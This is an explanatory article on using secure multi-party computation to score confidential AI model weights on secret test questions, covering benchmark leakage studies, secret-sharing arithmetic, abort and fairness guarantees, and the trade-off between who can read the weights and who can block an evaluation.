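# Secure multi-party computation for evaluating confidential AI models and data

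## How several parties can compute a score without showing their inputs

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs without learning anything beyond the agreed output. Danish farmers and a sugar company have used it to run an auction, and Estonian agencies have used it to link tax and education records. It can also test an AI model. One party inputs the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds), another inputs unpublished test questions, and the protocol outputs a score.

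The case for such a roundabout procedure starts from a conflict. The developer of a commercial model will not hand over its weights, which represent a very large investment and may have dangerous uses. The evaluator will not hand over its questions, because a developer who has them can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Sending the questions through the developer's programming interface (API) doesn't help, since the developer then sees every question in plain text. Contracts and promises to keep no logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to take them on trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, who tried secure hardware as a way out, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in the clear for the sake of protecting a benchmark, that is, a standard set of test questions. (Some evaluators do get weights, for work that requires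 looking inside the model.)

### How much test material leaks

Evaluators have reason to worry about leaks. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft Research system for private benchmarking, cites an estimate that researchers had leaked 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) made that estimate in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*. They collected 255 papers from roughly the first year of ChatGPT, kept the 212 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found that in 90 of these, researchers had entered benchmark items through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text from the website but not on text from the API, so they counted the website items as leaked.

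That measures exposure, since Balloccu and colleagues could not see whether OpenAI trained on any of the data. About 94% of the samples came from datasets that they treated as a whole, sometimes because a paper gave no details. Samples identified as test or development data make up 5.6%, or roughly 260,000.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later reported more direct evidence of training on test items. Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four public base models (models before any tuning for conversation) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep generating text after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test set, in order and with the right answers, though its input contained none of them. Over many such runs, it reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming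 problems, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a misspelling from the original. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average by 1.5 points.

Marking every leaked item wrong surely lowers the score too much, since the model could presumably have solved some of them unaided. ERNIE's real HumanEval score, for example, is almost certainly higher than the 3.66% that remains after the correction. The probe also errs in the other direction, because it misses items that a model has trained on but does not recite.

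*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared how 47 public models did on original and paraphrased questions from four older benchmarks. Contamination raised scores fairly evenly and rarely changed the order of the models. This is somewhat reassuring for a customer choosing between two products, but much less so for a safety evaluation, which often tests whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold. Inflation can put a model on the wrong side of that threshold even if it raises every model's score equally.

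The inflation may also be worse for larger models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment with language models whose training text contained from 0 to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so applying the result to today's leading models requires a large extrapolation.

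All of this concerns public benchmarks or questions that researchers gave away. It explains why an evaluator wants to keep a test secret, but it is not evidence that any developer has trained on a private test received under contract.

In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) prove, simply by defining such a model, that for any finite test of an open-ended task there exists a model that passes perfectly and gets everything outside the test wrong. Volkswagen's diesel engines came close to this, running clean under the known conditions of the emissions test and dirty on the road. A good score is therefore informative only if the developer built the model without knowing the test. Likewise, an evaluator who has the model can tailor a test to make it fail. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose using MPC to compute Eval(T, M), the score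 of model M on test T, so that neither side sees the other's input.

### The trusted person that a protocol imitates

If the developer and the evaluator trust the same person, the developer can give her the weights, the evaluator can give her the questions, and she can run the test privately, report the score and delete everything else. Rajore and colleagues' system supports this arrangement. It is much more efficient than MPC, which is meant for parties who cannot agree on someone to trust.

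To define security formally, Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, describes an ideal world in which an incorruptible outsider collects the inputs, computes the function and gives each party its prescribed output. In the real world, the parties exchange messages with one another instead. A protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack in the ideal world that produces essentially the same joint distribution of inputs and outputs for the attacker and the honest parties. An attacker in the ideal world can only choose the inputs its own parties submit and see the outputs they receive.

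Lindell argues against simply listing the desired properties, because a list may leave one out. Privacy and correctness both follow from the comparison with the ideal world. So does the requirement that a cheater choose its input without knowing anyone else's, which is easy to forget. In the ideal world, the imaginary person also always delivers the result, but many real protocols drop this guarantee.

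A protocol that perfectly imitates the ideal, in which a trusted person computes the score, has the same gaps as the ideal. The developer could give the trusted person the weights of a different model. The output can also reveal private inputs, even if the computation is secret. For example, if two people compute the average of their salaries, each can work out what the other earns.

Yao introduced the problem in 1982 in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, using the example of two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. He then generalised it to any number of people and any function of their secret numbers. In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a general protocol for three or more parties, whose security depends on certain computations being infeasible. A year later, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson removed that assumption for cases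 where each pair of parties has a private channel and few enough of the parties are corrupt. Practical systems took much longer. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018), Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek date the first notable implementation to 2004, when finding the median of two lists of ten numbers took over seven seconds. They estimate that speed has since improved by more than five orders of magnitude.

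### Who takes part, and who might cheat

An *input party* supplies a secret, a *computing party* runs the protocol on pieces of the secrets, and an *output party* receives the result. One organisation may fill all three roles, but in practice different organisations often fill them. Evans and colleagues report that in the Danish auction, farmers supplied bids for sugar beet contracts, while representatives of the sugar company, the farmers' association and a research project ran the computation.

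In a hypothetical AI evaluation, a developer holds the secret weights of a language model, and an evaluator holds unpublished questions with their correct answers. They could run a protocol between the two of them, as in Rajore and colleagues' system, but they instead enlist five research institutes as computing parties. The developer and evaluator are the input parties. They are also the output parties, because both will receive the score, which is the fraction of the questions that the model gets right.

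The model's architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together, is not kept secret. Rajore and colleagues note that MPC systems assume all participants know it, and the institutes presumably need it to know which operations to carry out. A developer who regards the architecture as a trade secret therefore needs protection beyond secret sharing of the weights.

The institutes can be trusted to different degrees. A *semi-honest* institute follows the protocol but tries to work out the weights from the messages it receives. A *malicious* institute may do anything, including sending false values, sending different values to different institutes, or going silent at the moment that suits it best. Between them is the *crashing* party (Lindell's term is "fail-stop"), which follows the protocol until it halts, for example because of a power cut.

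The definitions pessimistically assume that one adversary controls all the corrupt parties and combines what they see. The developer or the evaluator may be among them. A party can be corrupt without having done anything wrong, for example when an intruder controls an institute's server. Some definitions also let the adversary choose which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running.

Every guarantee comes with a *threshold* t, the largest number of corrupt computing parties, out of n, against which it holds. The threshold depends on the kind of corruption. The protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson tolerates semi-honest parties if they are fewer than half, and malicious ones if they are fewer than a third. With five institutes, it tolerates two semi-honest parties or one malicious party. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) describe CRYPTEN, a machine-learning framework from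 Facebook AI Research, and prove that its protocol keeps secrets from up to n − 1 colluding parties. This is a far stronger guarantee against eavesdropping, but the proof assumes that all the parties are semi-honest.

### Splitting a secret into shares

The institutes can compute on weights that none of them can see because each holds only a *share* of every weight. CrypTen uses additive sharing, the simplest method, in which the shares of a secret are random numbers that add up to it. All arithmetic is modulo some number Q, so totals wrap round like the hours on a clock.

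Take Q = 101 and a weight of 20. The developer might send the five institutes the shares 35, 80, 12, 64 and 31. They add up to 222, and 222 − 202 = 20. The developer drew the first four at random and chose the fifth to make the total come out right. Any four institutes that pool their shares still know nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one missing share that would fit, and all of these are equally likely. (Real weights are fractions. CrypTen multiplies them by a large constant and rounds to a whole number.)

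The drawback of this strong secrecy is that rebuilding any value, whether a weight or a finished score, takes all five shares. If one institute loses its share or refuses to send it, the other four are left with random numbers.

Shamir's scheme is more forgiving. It hides the secret in a random polynomial of degree at most t, arranged so that the value at 0 is the secret, and gives party i the value at i. The modulus has to be a prime larger than the number of parties. With t = 1 the polynomial is a straight line, which is enough to see how it works. Let the secret be 7, the modulus 11 and the line

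f(x) = 7 + 3x,

with the slope 3 drawn at random. The shares at 1 to 4 are 10, 2, 5 and 8, the second being 13 − 11 and so on. A fifth holder would get 0, which is as good a share as any other.

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret, f(0). Holders 1 and 2 have the values 10 and 2, so f changes by −8 at each step, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the secret, 7. Holders 2 and 4 can double the value at 2 and subtract the value at 4, which gives 4 − 8 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. A single holder learns nothing about the secret. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, there is a line through it and holder 1's point (1, 10), and no guess is more likely than another.

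In general, any t + 1 shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and t shares reveal nothing about it. With five institutes and t = 2, any three can combine their shares to read the weights, so the weights are still recoverable if the other two lose theirs. Raising t means more institutes would have to collude to steal the weights, but fewer lost shares would make the weights unrecoverable.

### Computing on the shares

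Any function comes down to additions and multiplications, and for a neural network this is not much of a stretch, because each layer mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. (Comparisons, such as checking an answer against the correct one, take extra steps. CrypTen handles them by converting the shares into shares of single bits.)

Addition is easy. Suppose a second secret, 2, has the line g(x) = 2 + 5x, again modulo 11, and each holder computes both the sum and the product of its two shares.

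| Holder | Share of 7 | Share of 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The sums lie on the line 9 + 8x, whose value at 0 is 9, or 7 + 2. The holders have not sent each other any messages. Adding additive shares works the same way, and so does multiplying a shared secret by a number that everyone knows.

The products lie on the curve (7 + 3x)(2 + 5x), which is 3 + 8x + 4x² modulo 11. Its value at 0 is correct, since 7 × 2 = 14 and 14 − 11 = 3. But the curve is a parabola, so it takes three holders to find the 3, although two could rebuild either secret. Holders 1 and 2 alone would now get 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, which is wrong. Another multiplication would require even more holders, and there would soon be too few in the example.

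The parties therefore have to communicate after each multiplication to bring the degree back down. Lindell describes a method in which the parties prepare in advance two sharings of a random number r that none of them knows, one of degree 2t and one of degree t. Each party subtracts its degree-2t share of r from its product and publishes the difference. Combining the differences gives the true product minus r, which looks random to anyone who does not know r. Each party then adds this public number to its degree-t share of r. The r cancels, leaving a degree-t sharing of the product.

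A single institute can block the evaluation under this basic protocol by crashing or refusing to answer. With five institutes and t = 2, the products lie on a curve of degree 4, which takes five points to determine. All five institutes therefore have to answer at every multiplication, although three of them together could read the weights.

Additive shares cannot be multiplied share by share. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the product contains x₁y₂, and neither holder knows both factors. CrypTen solves this with a *Beaver triple*, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. The triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all held as shares. It does not depend on the weights or the questions, so it can be generated before either arrives, in a step called preprocessing.

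Suppose the institutes hold shares of x = 20 and y = 3, and of the triple (4, 9, 36). No institute knows any of these five numbers. The institutes multiply x and y as follows.

1. Each institute subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and publishes both differences. Added up, they give ε = 20 − 4 = 16 and δ = 3 − 9 = −6.
2. Each institute computes its share of c + εb + aδ + εδ. Since ε and δ are now public, this takes only local arithmetic. (One institute, agreed in advance, adds the last term.)
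3. The new shares add up to 36 + 144 − 24 − 96 = 60, which is 20 × 3.

The formula is (a + ε)(b + δ) multiplied out. In a real run, the institutes keep the product as shares instead of adding them up in the third step. They feed those shares into the next operation and open only the final score.

Publishing ε = 16 reveals nothing about x, because a was random over the whole range of the modulus, so any x could produce a difference of 16. But if the institutes used the same a to mask a second weight, the difference between the two published values would equal the difference between the weights. Each multiplication therefore needs a fresh triple, and a neural network requires a great many of them.

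In CrypTen, a trusted third party generates the triples. The method therefore still relies on a trusted party, although this one never handles the weights. Anyone who knows that a is 4 and sees that ε is 16 can work out x, so the supplier of the triples must not collude with even one institute. If the supplier stops work, the evaluation stops too. Knott and colleagues planned to add cryptographic methods that need no such supplier.

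The procedure also relies on the institutes publishing true differences. If one of them adds 1 to its difference for x, ε becomes 17, the shares add up to 63 instead of 60, and the others cannot detect the error from the arithmetic.

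## What a protocol promises when a party cheats or stops

Suppose that the five institutes have finished the computation and that each holds an additive share of the score. Only the last message remains, in which every institute sends its share to the developer and to the evaluator. Institute 5 waits until the other four have sent theirs, and then stops. (The formal definitions allow for this. They let the adversary read the honest parties' messages in each round before it chooses its own.)

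A protocol can give one of five guarantees, which determine what the honest parties get if another party cheats or stops. Damgård, Magri and colleagues define all five in *Broadcast-Optimal Two Round MPC with an Honest Majority* by varying what the corrupt parties can make the trusted party do in the ideal world.

The weakest guarantee is *selective abort*. Every honest party gets either the correct output or nothing, and the cheater can choose which of them get nothing. For example, Institute 5 could send its share to the developer but not to the evaluator. An honest developer would then have the score, while the evaluator would have only four random-looking numbers. In the ideal world, the trusted person gives the corrupt parties their outputs first, and they then tell her which honest parties should get nothing.

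Under *unanimous abort*, the honest parties either all get the output or all report failure. If the developer and the evaluator are both honest, institute 5 can no longer give the score to only one of them, but it can still leave both without a score. The guarantee covers only honest parties, so a developer colluding with institute 5 can privately get the fifth share from it and read the score. If the score is embarrassing, institute 5 can then withhold the share from the evaluator.

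With *identifiable abort*, the evaluator still has no score, but it and the four honest institutes agree on the identity of one corrupt party. They never blame an honest party, but the cheaters can choose which of them is identified, so the evaluator may learn about institute 5 and never suspect the developer. Cohen and Lindell (2017) point out in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that identifiable abort prevents anyone from blocking run after run without being caught.

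With *fairness*, the corrupt parties can abort only before the trusted person tells them anything. If a run is interrupted, either the developer and the evaluator both have the score or neither does. A party cannot block a score because it is low, since it would have to abort before seeing it.

With *guaranteed output delivery*, the trusted person refuses any request to abort, and the evaluator gets the correct score whatever institute 5 does. Shamir sharing would be enough if institute 5 only withheld its share of the score, because with t = 2 any three shares determine the score and the evaluator would still have four. The protocol needs additional mechanisms to handle false shares or a party that stops in the middle of a multiplication.

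Even this guarantee does not ensure that every party supplies an input. If a party supplies none, the trusted person in Cohen and Lindell's definition continues with a default value. If a developer never submits any weights, the protocol could therefore output a score for a model whose weights are all zero. Only something outside the protocol, such as a contract or a law, can make the developer take part.

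The five guarantees cannot be ranked in a single order of strength, because neither fairness nor identifiable abort implies the other. Both imply unanimous abort, and guaranteed output delivery implies all the others. If a fair protocol aborts, the cheaters learn nothing, but they may remain anonymous. With identifiable abort, the honest parties can identify at least one cheater, but the cheaters may have learned the score. An evaluator who worries that a developer will suppress bad scores therefore needs fairness more than identifiable abort.

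Building a protocol that is fair but doesn't guarantee an output is easy. Cohen and Lindell start with a protocol that guarantees an output and add an opening round in which every party announces "OK". If any party doesn't, everyone stops. Any party can therefore block the evaluation, but only before it knows anything about the score. Some developers might insist on such a round as a last chance to withdraw.

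### Why a party can gain by stopping early

When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, no protocol can provide fairness for every function. Cleve proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) using a simple task in which two parties exchange messages to agree on a random bit.

A party can bias a naive coin-tossing protocol by stopping early. In this protocol, A sends a random bit, B replies with another, and the coin is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If either party goes silent, the other tosses its own coin instead. B sees A's bit before replying, so B already knows the result. If B wants a 0, it replies when the result is 0 and goes silent when it is 1. When B goes silent, A's own coin comes up 0 half the time, so A gets a 0 with probability 3/4 overall. Making B commit to its bit in advance, as if in a sealed envelope,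 would prevent B from lying about the bit but not from refusing to reveal it.

Cleve proved that even a cleverer protocol with many rounds cannot solve this. The proof tracks the bit that each side would output if the other stopped.

Suppose the protocol has r rounds, and in each round A sends a message and B answers. Let aᵢ be the bit that A outputs if B stops replying from round i on, and let bᵢ be the bit that B outputs if A sends nothing after its message in round i. Each party can compute its current bit privately before it sends its next message. For simplicity, assume that the bits are unbiased at the start and that A and B always agree after a complete run.

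1. Before any messages, the two bits are a₁ and b₀. They are independent, so they agree with probability 1/2.
2. After a complete run, the bits are aᵣ₊₁ and bᵣ, which agree with probability 1.
3. Between these two points there are 2r messages, each of which updates the bit of the party receiving it. The probability of agreement rises by 1/2 in total, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4r) or more.
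4. Suppose that this is A's message in round i, which changes B's bit from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ. If A wants the coin to be 0, it looks at aᵢ before sending. If aᵢ is 0, A sends the message and then stops, and B outputs bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A stops at once, and B outputs bᵢ₋₁. If A wants a 1, it does the reverse.

The bias that A achieves towards 0 with the first strategy is

Pr[aᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0] + Pr[aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ₋₁ = 0] − 1/2,

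and the bias towards 1 with the reverse strategy is the same expression with 0 and 1 exchanged. Added together, they come to

Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁],

which is exactly the rise in agreement caused by the message. The sum is therefore at least 1/(4r), and one of the two strategies must shift B's coin by at least 1/(8r). If the crucial message is B's, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. In the naive protocol, all the agreement arrives with B's only message, and each of B's two strategies gains 1/4.

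Cleve's theorem is a little more general. If the two sides of an r-round protocol agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, at least one of 4r + 1 strategies achieves a bias of at least ε/(4r + 1). With perfect agreement and 100 rounds, that is 1/802, or about an eighth of a percentage point. Cleve notes that many applications can tolerate a bias that shrinks as rounds are added. But such a bias falls short of the usual cryptographic standard, which requires it to shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the security parameter, the number that sets the strength of the protocol.

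Better encryption does not help, because the attacker sends only honest messages and chooses when to stop. Adding parties does not help either if too many are corrupt. Cleve shows this by dividing the parties into two camps and treating each as a single party. Beimel, Omri and Orlov summarise the result in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*: if at least half the parties can be malicious, they can bias the coin by an amount of order 1/r. That threshold is three parties among five institutes, or one if the developer and the evaluator run the protocol by themselves.

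The theorem on coin tossing also applies to functions of private inputs. If two parties could compute XOR fairly, they could toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit. The theorem rules this out, so XOR has no fair protocol, and no general method can make every function fair. But the theorem does not rule out privacy, correctness or identifiable abort, even without an honest majority, and some functions may still have fair protocols.

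### What two parties can still compute fairly

Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, gave fair protocols for AND, OR and, when the number of possible fortunes is not too large, Yao's millionaires' problem. For about two decades before that, cryptographers had generally assumed that two parties could compute nothing of interest fairly.

In the protocol for the millionaires' problem, the parties first run an ordinary protocol with abort, which gives them shares of a list of values. They then exchange these shares one round at a time. A party with i million learns the answer in round i. The shares carry authentication tags, so sending a false share counts as stopping.

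Suppose Anna has 3 million and Ben has 5 million, and they want to find out whether Anna is richer. In round 3, Anna learns that she is not. If she stops in round 4, before Ben has his answer, he assumes that she has 4 million and correctly concludes that she is not richer. If Ben had 2 million instead, he would have learned the answer in round 2, before she did. Anna could stop before round 3, and Ben might then reach a wrong conclusion, but she would not have learned the answer herself, and she could have caused the same result by entering a smaller fortune.

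The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, which makes the method impractical for model weights. A single 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, and two have more than four billion combinations.

Gordon and colleagues also found fair protocols for some functions that contain XOR. Their example is a table of 0s and 1s that can be read as a very small AI evaluation. The evaluator's secret input is the correct answer to one yes-or-no question, the developer's is the model's answer, and the output is 1 if the model is wrong.

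| Model's answer | Correct answer: yes | Correct answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

If the model always had to output yes or no, this function would be XOR and fairness would be impossible, but the third row makes fairness possible. The protocol secretly chooses a round, giving each round a one-in-five chance if no earlier round was chosen. Before that round, each party receives results computed from its own input and a random input for the other side. From that round on, it receives the true result. If one party stops, the other outputs the last value it received. A cheater can gain only by stopping in the chosen round, and it cannot tell which round that is because a false result looks just like a true one. Gordon and colleagues prove that any fair protocol for a function containing XOR, including this one, needs a number of rounds that grows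 faster than the logarithm of the security parameter.

Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, later determined exactly which functions two parties can compute fairly when the output is a single bit that both receive. A function qualifies if and only if, when it is written as a table like the one above, some combination of the rows, or of the columns, with coefficients that add up to 1, is all 0s or all 1s. The bottom row of the table above meets this condition by itself. XOR does not meet it. Its rows and its columns are both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so every permitted combination has entries that add up to 1, which rules out (0, 0) and (1, 1).

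By this criterion, a pass-or-fail evaluation qualifies if some possible model fails every possible test, as a model with meaningless weights presumably would. This is encouraging in theory but probably has no practical use, because the number of rounds depends on the function, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a manageable number for inputs the size of a language model. The criterion also does not cover percentage scores, which take more than one bit.

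### How many cheats, and over what kind of network

If enough parties are honest, this difficulty does not arise for any function. *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) collects the thresholds that researchers established in the 1980s.

- If t < n/3, the parties can compute any function with guaranteed output delivery, using only links between pairs of parties. If the links are private, security can even be perfect, which means that it holds against unlimited computing power with no probability of error. Five institutes can tolerate one cheat in this way.
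- If t < n/2, they can do the same if they also have a *broadcast channel*. Five institutes can then tolerate two cheats.
- If t ≥ n/2, general protocols provide only security with abort, and they rely on cryptographic assumptions.

The theorems usually assume that every party has an input and takes part in the computation, whereas in the example the honest majority must come from the institutes. The definitions also assume that messages between honest parties arrive on time, so a long network failure can stop an evaluation even under a protocol that guarantees an output.

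A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, even if the sender is corrupt. Over ordinary links between pairs, a corrupt institute can send 0 to one party and 1 to another. With three parties, one of them corrupt, the receivers cannot reliably detect who cheated by comparing what they received. If the sender tells B "0" and C reports having received "1", B cannot tell whether the sender sent different values or C is lying. More generally, parties who start with nothing but pairwise links can achieve broadcast only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt (t < n/3).

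Digital signatures remove this limit, because C can then show B the "1" with the sender's signature on it. Cohen and Lindell note that parties with a *public-key infrastructure*, a trusted list of everyone's signature-checking keys, can broadcast securely no matter how many of them are corrupt. Five well-known institutes could presumably exchange keys beforehand without much trouble, but they would have to be careful when running several evaluations at once. Goldwasser and Lindell explain that if a third or more of the parties may be corrupt, this kind of broadcast can fail across many simultaneous runs unless each run has a unique identifier.

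Even with signatures, broadcast takes several rounds because the parties have to pass signed messages around, which is a problem if the protocol has to be very short. Damgård and colleagues worked out what is possible in exactly two rounds with an honest majority. For five institutes and one cheater, ordinary links are enough for guaranteed output delivery. With two cheaters, ordinary links allow only selective abort, even if the institutes already have a public-key infrastructure. Adding broadcast in only the first round restores guaranteed output delivery, while adding it in only the second allows identifiable abort but not fairness. If a protocol with broadcast in only the second round were fair, cheaters could send inconsistent messages in the first round and use the second-round messages to compute the output for two different inputs of their own, which would violate privacy.

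Parties with no broadcast channel and no keys set up in advance can still get selective abort, even if all but one of them cheat. Goldwasser and Lindell replace each broadcast with an echo. The sender sends its value to everyone, the recipients tell one another what they received, and anyone who sees a discrepancy aborts. Some honest parties may abort while others continue, but no two honest parties accept different values.

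### When a fair protocol can also guarantee a score

Researchers often used fairness and guaranteed output delivery as synonyms. Cohen and Lindell showed that the two are equivalent in some settings but not in others.

With two parties, a fair protocol can be used to guarantee the honest party an output. If the developer stops, the evaluator knows who stopped and can compute the function with a default input in place of the developer's. With three or more parties, an honest party may see that the run has failed without knowing whose input to replace, and replacing an honest party's input would make the result wrong.

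A fair protocol that also identifies a cheater solves this problem. The honest parties expel the cheater, substitute a default for its input and start again. They need at most t + 1 runs, or at most three if two of the five institutes are corrupt. Restarting is safe because a failed run of a fair protocol reveals nothing about the output. Without fairness, restarting would be risky even if the protocol identified the cheater, because a developer who had seen a poor score could enter different weights in the second run.

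With a broadcast channel, the parties can turn any fair protocol into one that identifies cheaters, by proving that each message follows the rules without revealing the secrets behind it. If a proof fails, they record who cheated but finish the protocol, because the cheaters may already have the output and stopping would deprive the honest parties of it. Fairness and guaranteed output delivery are therefore equivalent whenever broadcast is available. They are also equivalent if corrupt parties can do nothing worse than crash, since nobody then makes false accusations.

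Without broadcast, when a third or more of the parties may be corrupt, some functions can be computed with fairness but not with guaranteed output delivery. Cohen and Lindell's example is a majority vote among three parties, which has a fair protocol. If it also had a protocol with guaranteed output delivery, the parties could use it to broadcast a bit. The sender would give its bit to the other two, and all three would enter the bit they held into the vote. Everyone would get the same result, and if the sender was honest, one corrupt receiver could not outvote the other two parties. But broadcast is impossible for three parties when one may be corrupt and there is no prior setup. By similar reasoning, 110 of the 256 functions that take one bit from each of three parties have no protocol with guaranteed output delivery.

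AND and OR are exceptions. Any party can force an AND to be 0 by entering a 0, so if a fair run fails, the honest parties can output 0, which the cheaters could have forced anyway. A pass-or-fail evaluation could likewise count an unfinished run as a fail, provided that the developer could always have submitted a broken model and the evaluator an impossible test. This rule is sound only if the protocol is fair, because otherwise an evaluator could see a pass and turn it into a fail by stopping.

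Identifiable abort also depends on broadcast. If a third or more of the parties might be corrupt, parties with only ordinary links cannot compute every function with identifiable abort. If they could, they could set up a public-key infrastructure by expelling a named cheater after each failed attempt until an attempt succeeded. They could then use the keys to broadcast, which Cohen and Lindell note is impossible from that starting point. The obstacle is that a party who receives nothing can complain but cannot prove it, so the others know that either the accuser or the accused is corrupt, but not which.

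Unanimous abort and fairness need no such outside help, because the parties can try to set up signing keys among themselves before they enter any secrets. If a cheater spoils the attempt, they all stop without revealing anything. The table gives the requirements for computing an arbitrary function, where "one party" means one corrupt computing party.

| Guarantee | Majority required | Channel required | Can one party block the score? |
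|---|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | None (t < n) | Links between pairs | Yes, and it can choose which honest parties go without |
| Unanimous abort | None (t < n) | Links between pairs | Yes, for all honest parties together |
| Identifiable abort | None (t < n) | Broadcast or keys agreed in advance; links between pairs are enough if t < n/3 | Yes, but the honest parties learn the name of a cheater |
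| Fairness | More than half honest (t < n/2) | Links between pairs | Yes, but only before any cheater learns the score |
| Guaranteed output delivery | More than half honest (t < n/2) | Broadcast or keys agreed in advance | No |
| Guaranteed output delivery | More than two-thirds honest (t < n/3) | Links between pairs | No |

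## Working out who can block an evaluation and who can read the weights

The developer wants it to be hard for the institutes to read the weights, and the evaluator wants it to be hard for them to block the score. These aims conflict, and we can calculate by how much using the sizes of two groups. The *reading group*, of size r, is the smallest set of computing parties that can together rebuild the weights. The *blocking group*, of size b, is the smallest set that can prevent a result.

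Suppose that n institutes hold shares of the weights and that n − r + 1 of them stop. That leaves r − 1, one too few to read the weights. If these r − 1 could still finish an evaluation, they could do the same when nobody had stopped, simply by ignoring the others. They could then score the weights on questions of their own choosing, as often as they liked, and the weights would hardly be secret from them. So they must not be able to finish, which means that n − r + 1 parties are enough to block:

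b ≤ n − r + 1, or b + r ≤ n + 1.

If reading the weights takes all n institutes, then r = n and b = 1, so any one institute can block an evaluation. A developer who insists that stealing the weights must require every institute to collude therefore gives each institute a veto.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had this problem in its own 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of a key, and decrypting the result took all three parts, so r was 3 and b was 1. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) recounts that one trustee lost his part and the association had to annul the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the repeat election, they let any two trustees decrypt the result, so r and b are both 2. The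 election can now survive the loss of one key, but two trustees can collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. In both schemes, r and b add up to 4, the highest total possible with three trustees.

The inequality also covers a single trusted institute, for which r and b are both 1. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to which data owners submit unpublished tests and developers submit models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. If a developer submits its model's weights, NIST can read them or stop the evaluation on its own.

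With more institutes there is a choice, and the table shows two extremes for different values of n. In the first, reading the weights takes every institute. In the second, b is as large as possible for a protocol that must guarantee an output against malicious institutes, and r is the largest value that the inequality then allows. This guarantee requires fewer than half of the institutes to be malicious if they have broadcast or agreed keys, and fewer than a third if they have only links between pairs.

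| Institutes (n) | All must collude to read | Hardest to block, with broadcast or agreed keys | Hardest to block, with links between pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | r = 2, b = 1 | r = 2, b = 1 | r = 2, b = 1 |
| 3 | r = 3, b = 1 | r = 2, b = 2 | r = 3, b = 1 |
| 4 | r = 4, b = 1 | r = 3, b = 2 | r = 3, b = 2 |
| 5 | r = 5, b = 1 | r = 3, b = 3 | r = 4, b = 2 |
| 7 | r = 7, b = 1 | r = 4, b = 4 | r = 5, b = 3 |

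If two parties run an evaluation and neither may read the other's secret alone, at least one of them can block it. Three parties can prevent any one of them from blocking it, provided they have a broadcast channel or agreed keys. Adding a fourth party doesn't make blocking harder, but it makes it possible to set stricter conditions for reading the secrets.

These are upper limits, and a particular protocol may be well below them. With five institutes and t = 2, the basic multiplication method has r = 3 and b = 1, which add up to 4, while the limit is 6.

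The threshold counts treat all institutes alike, so they are correct only if the institutes act independently. *More Robust Multiparty Protocols with Oblivious Transfer* makes explicit assumptions about which parties might collude, and an evaluation needs the same kind of check. If two of five institutes answer to the same ministry, and it takes three to read the weights or block an evaluation, that ministry needs only one other institute to do either.

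### When a protocol can beat the inequality

The derivation assumes that the institutes already hold the weights when someone stops participating. If the owners of the secrets can still re-enter them, a protocol can sometimes do better. In *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (2006), Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They distinguish a standard computation, in which each party enters one input and receives one output, from a *reactive* one, which runs in several stages and keeps secrets between them.

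The inequality b + r ≤ n + 1 holds for reactive computations. Ishai and colleagues show that if s + t ≥ n, no general protocol can both guarantee an output against s malicious parties and keep secrets from t semi-honest ones, even if the malicious parties only stop participating. A general protocol therefore needs s + t < n, and substituting s = b − 1 and t = r − 1 gives the inequality.

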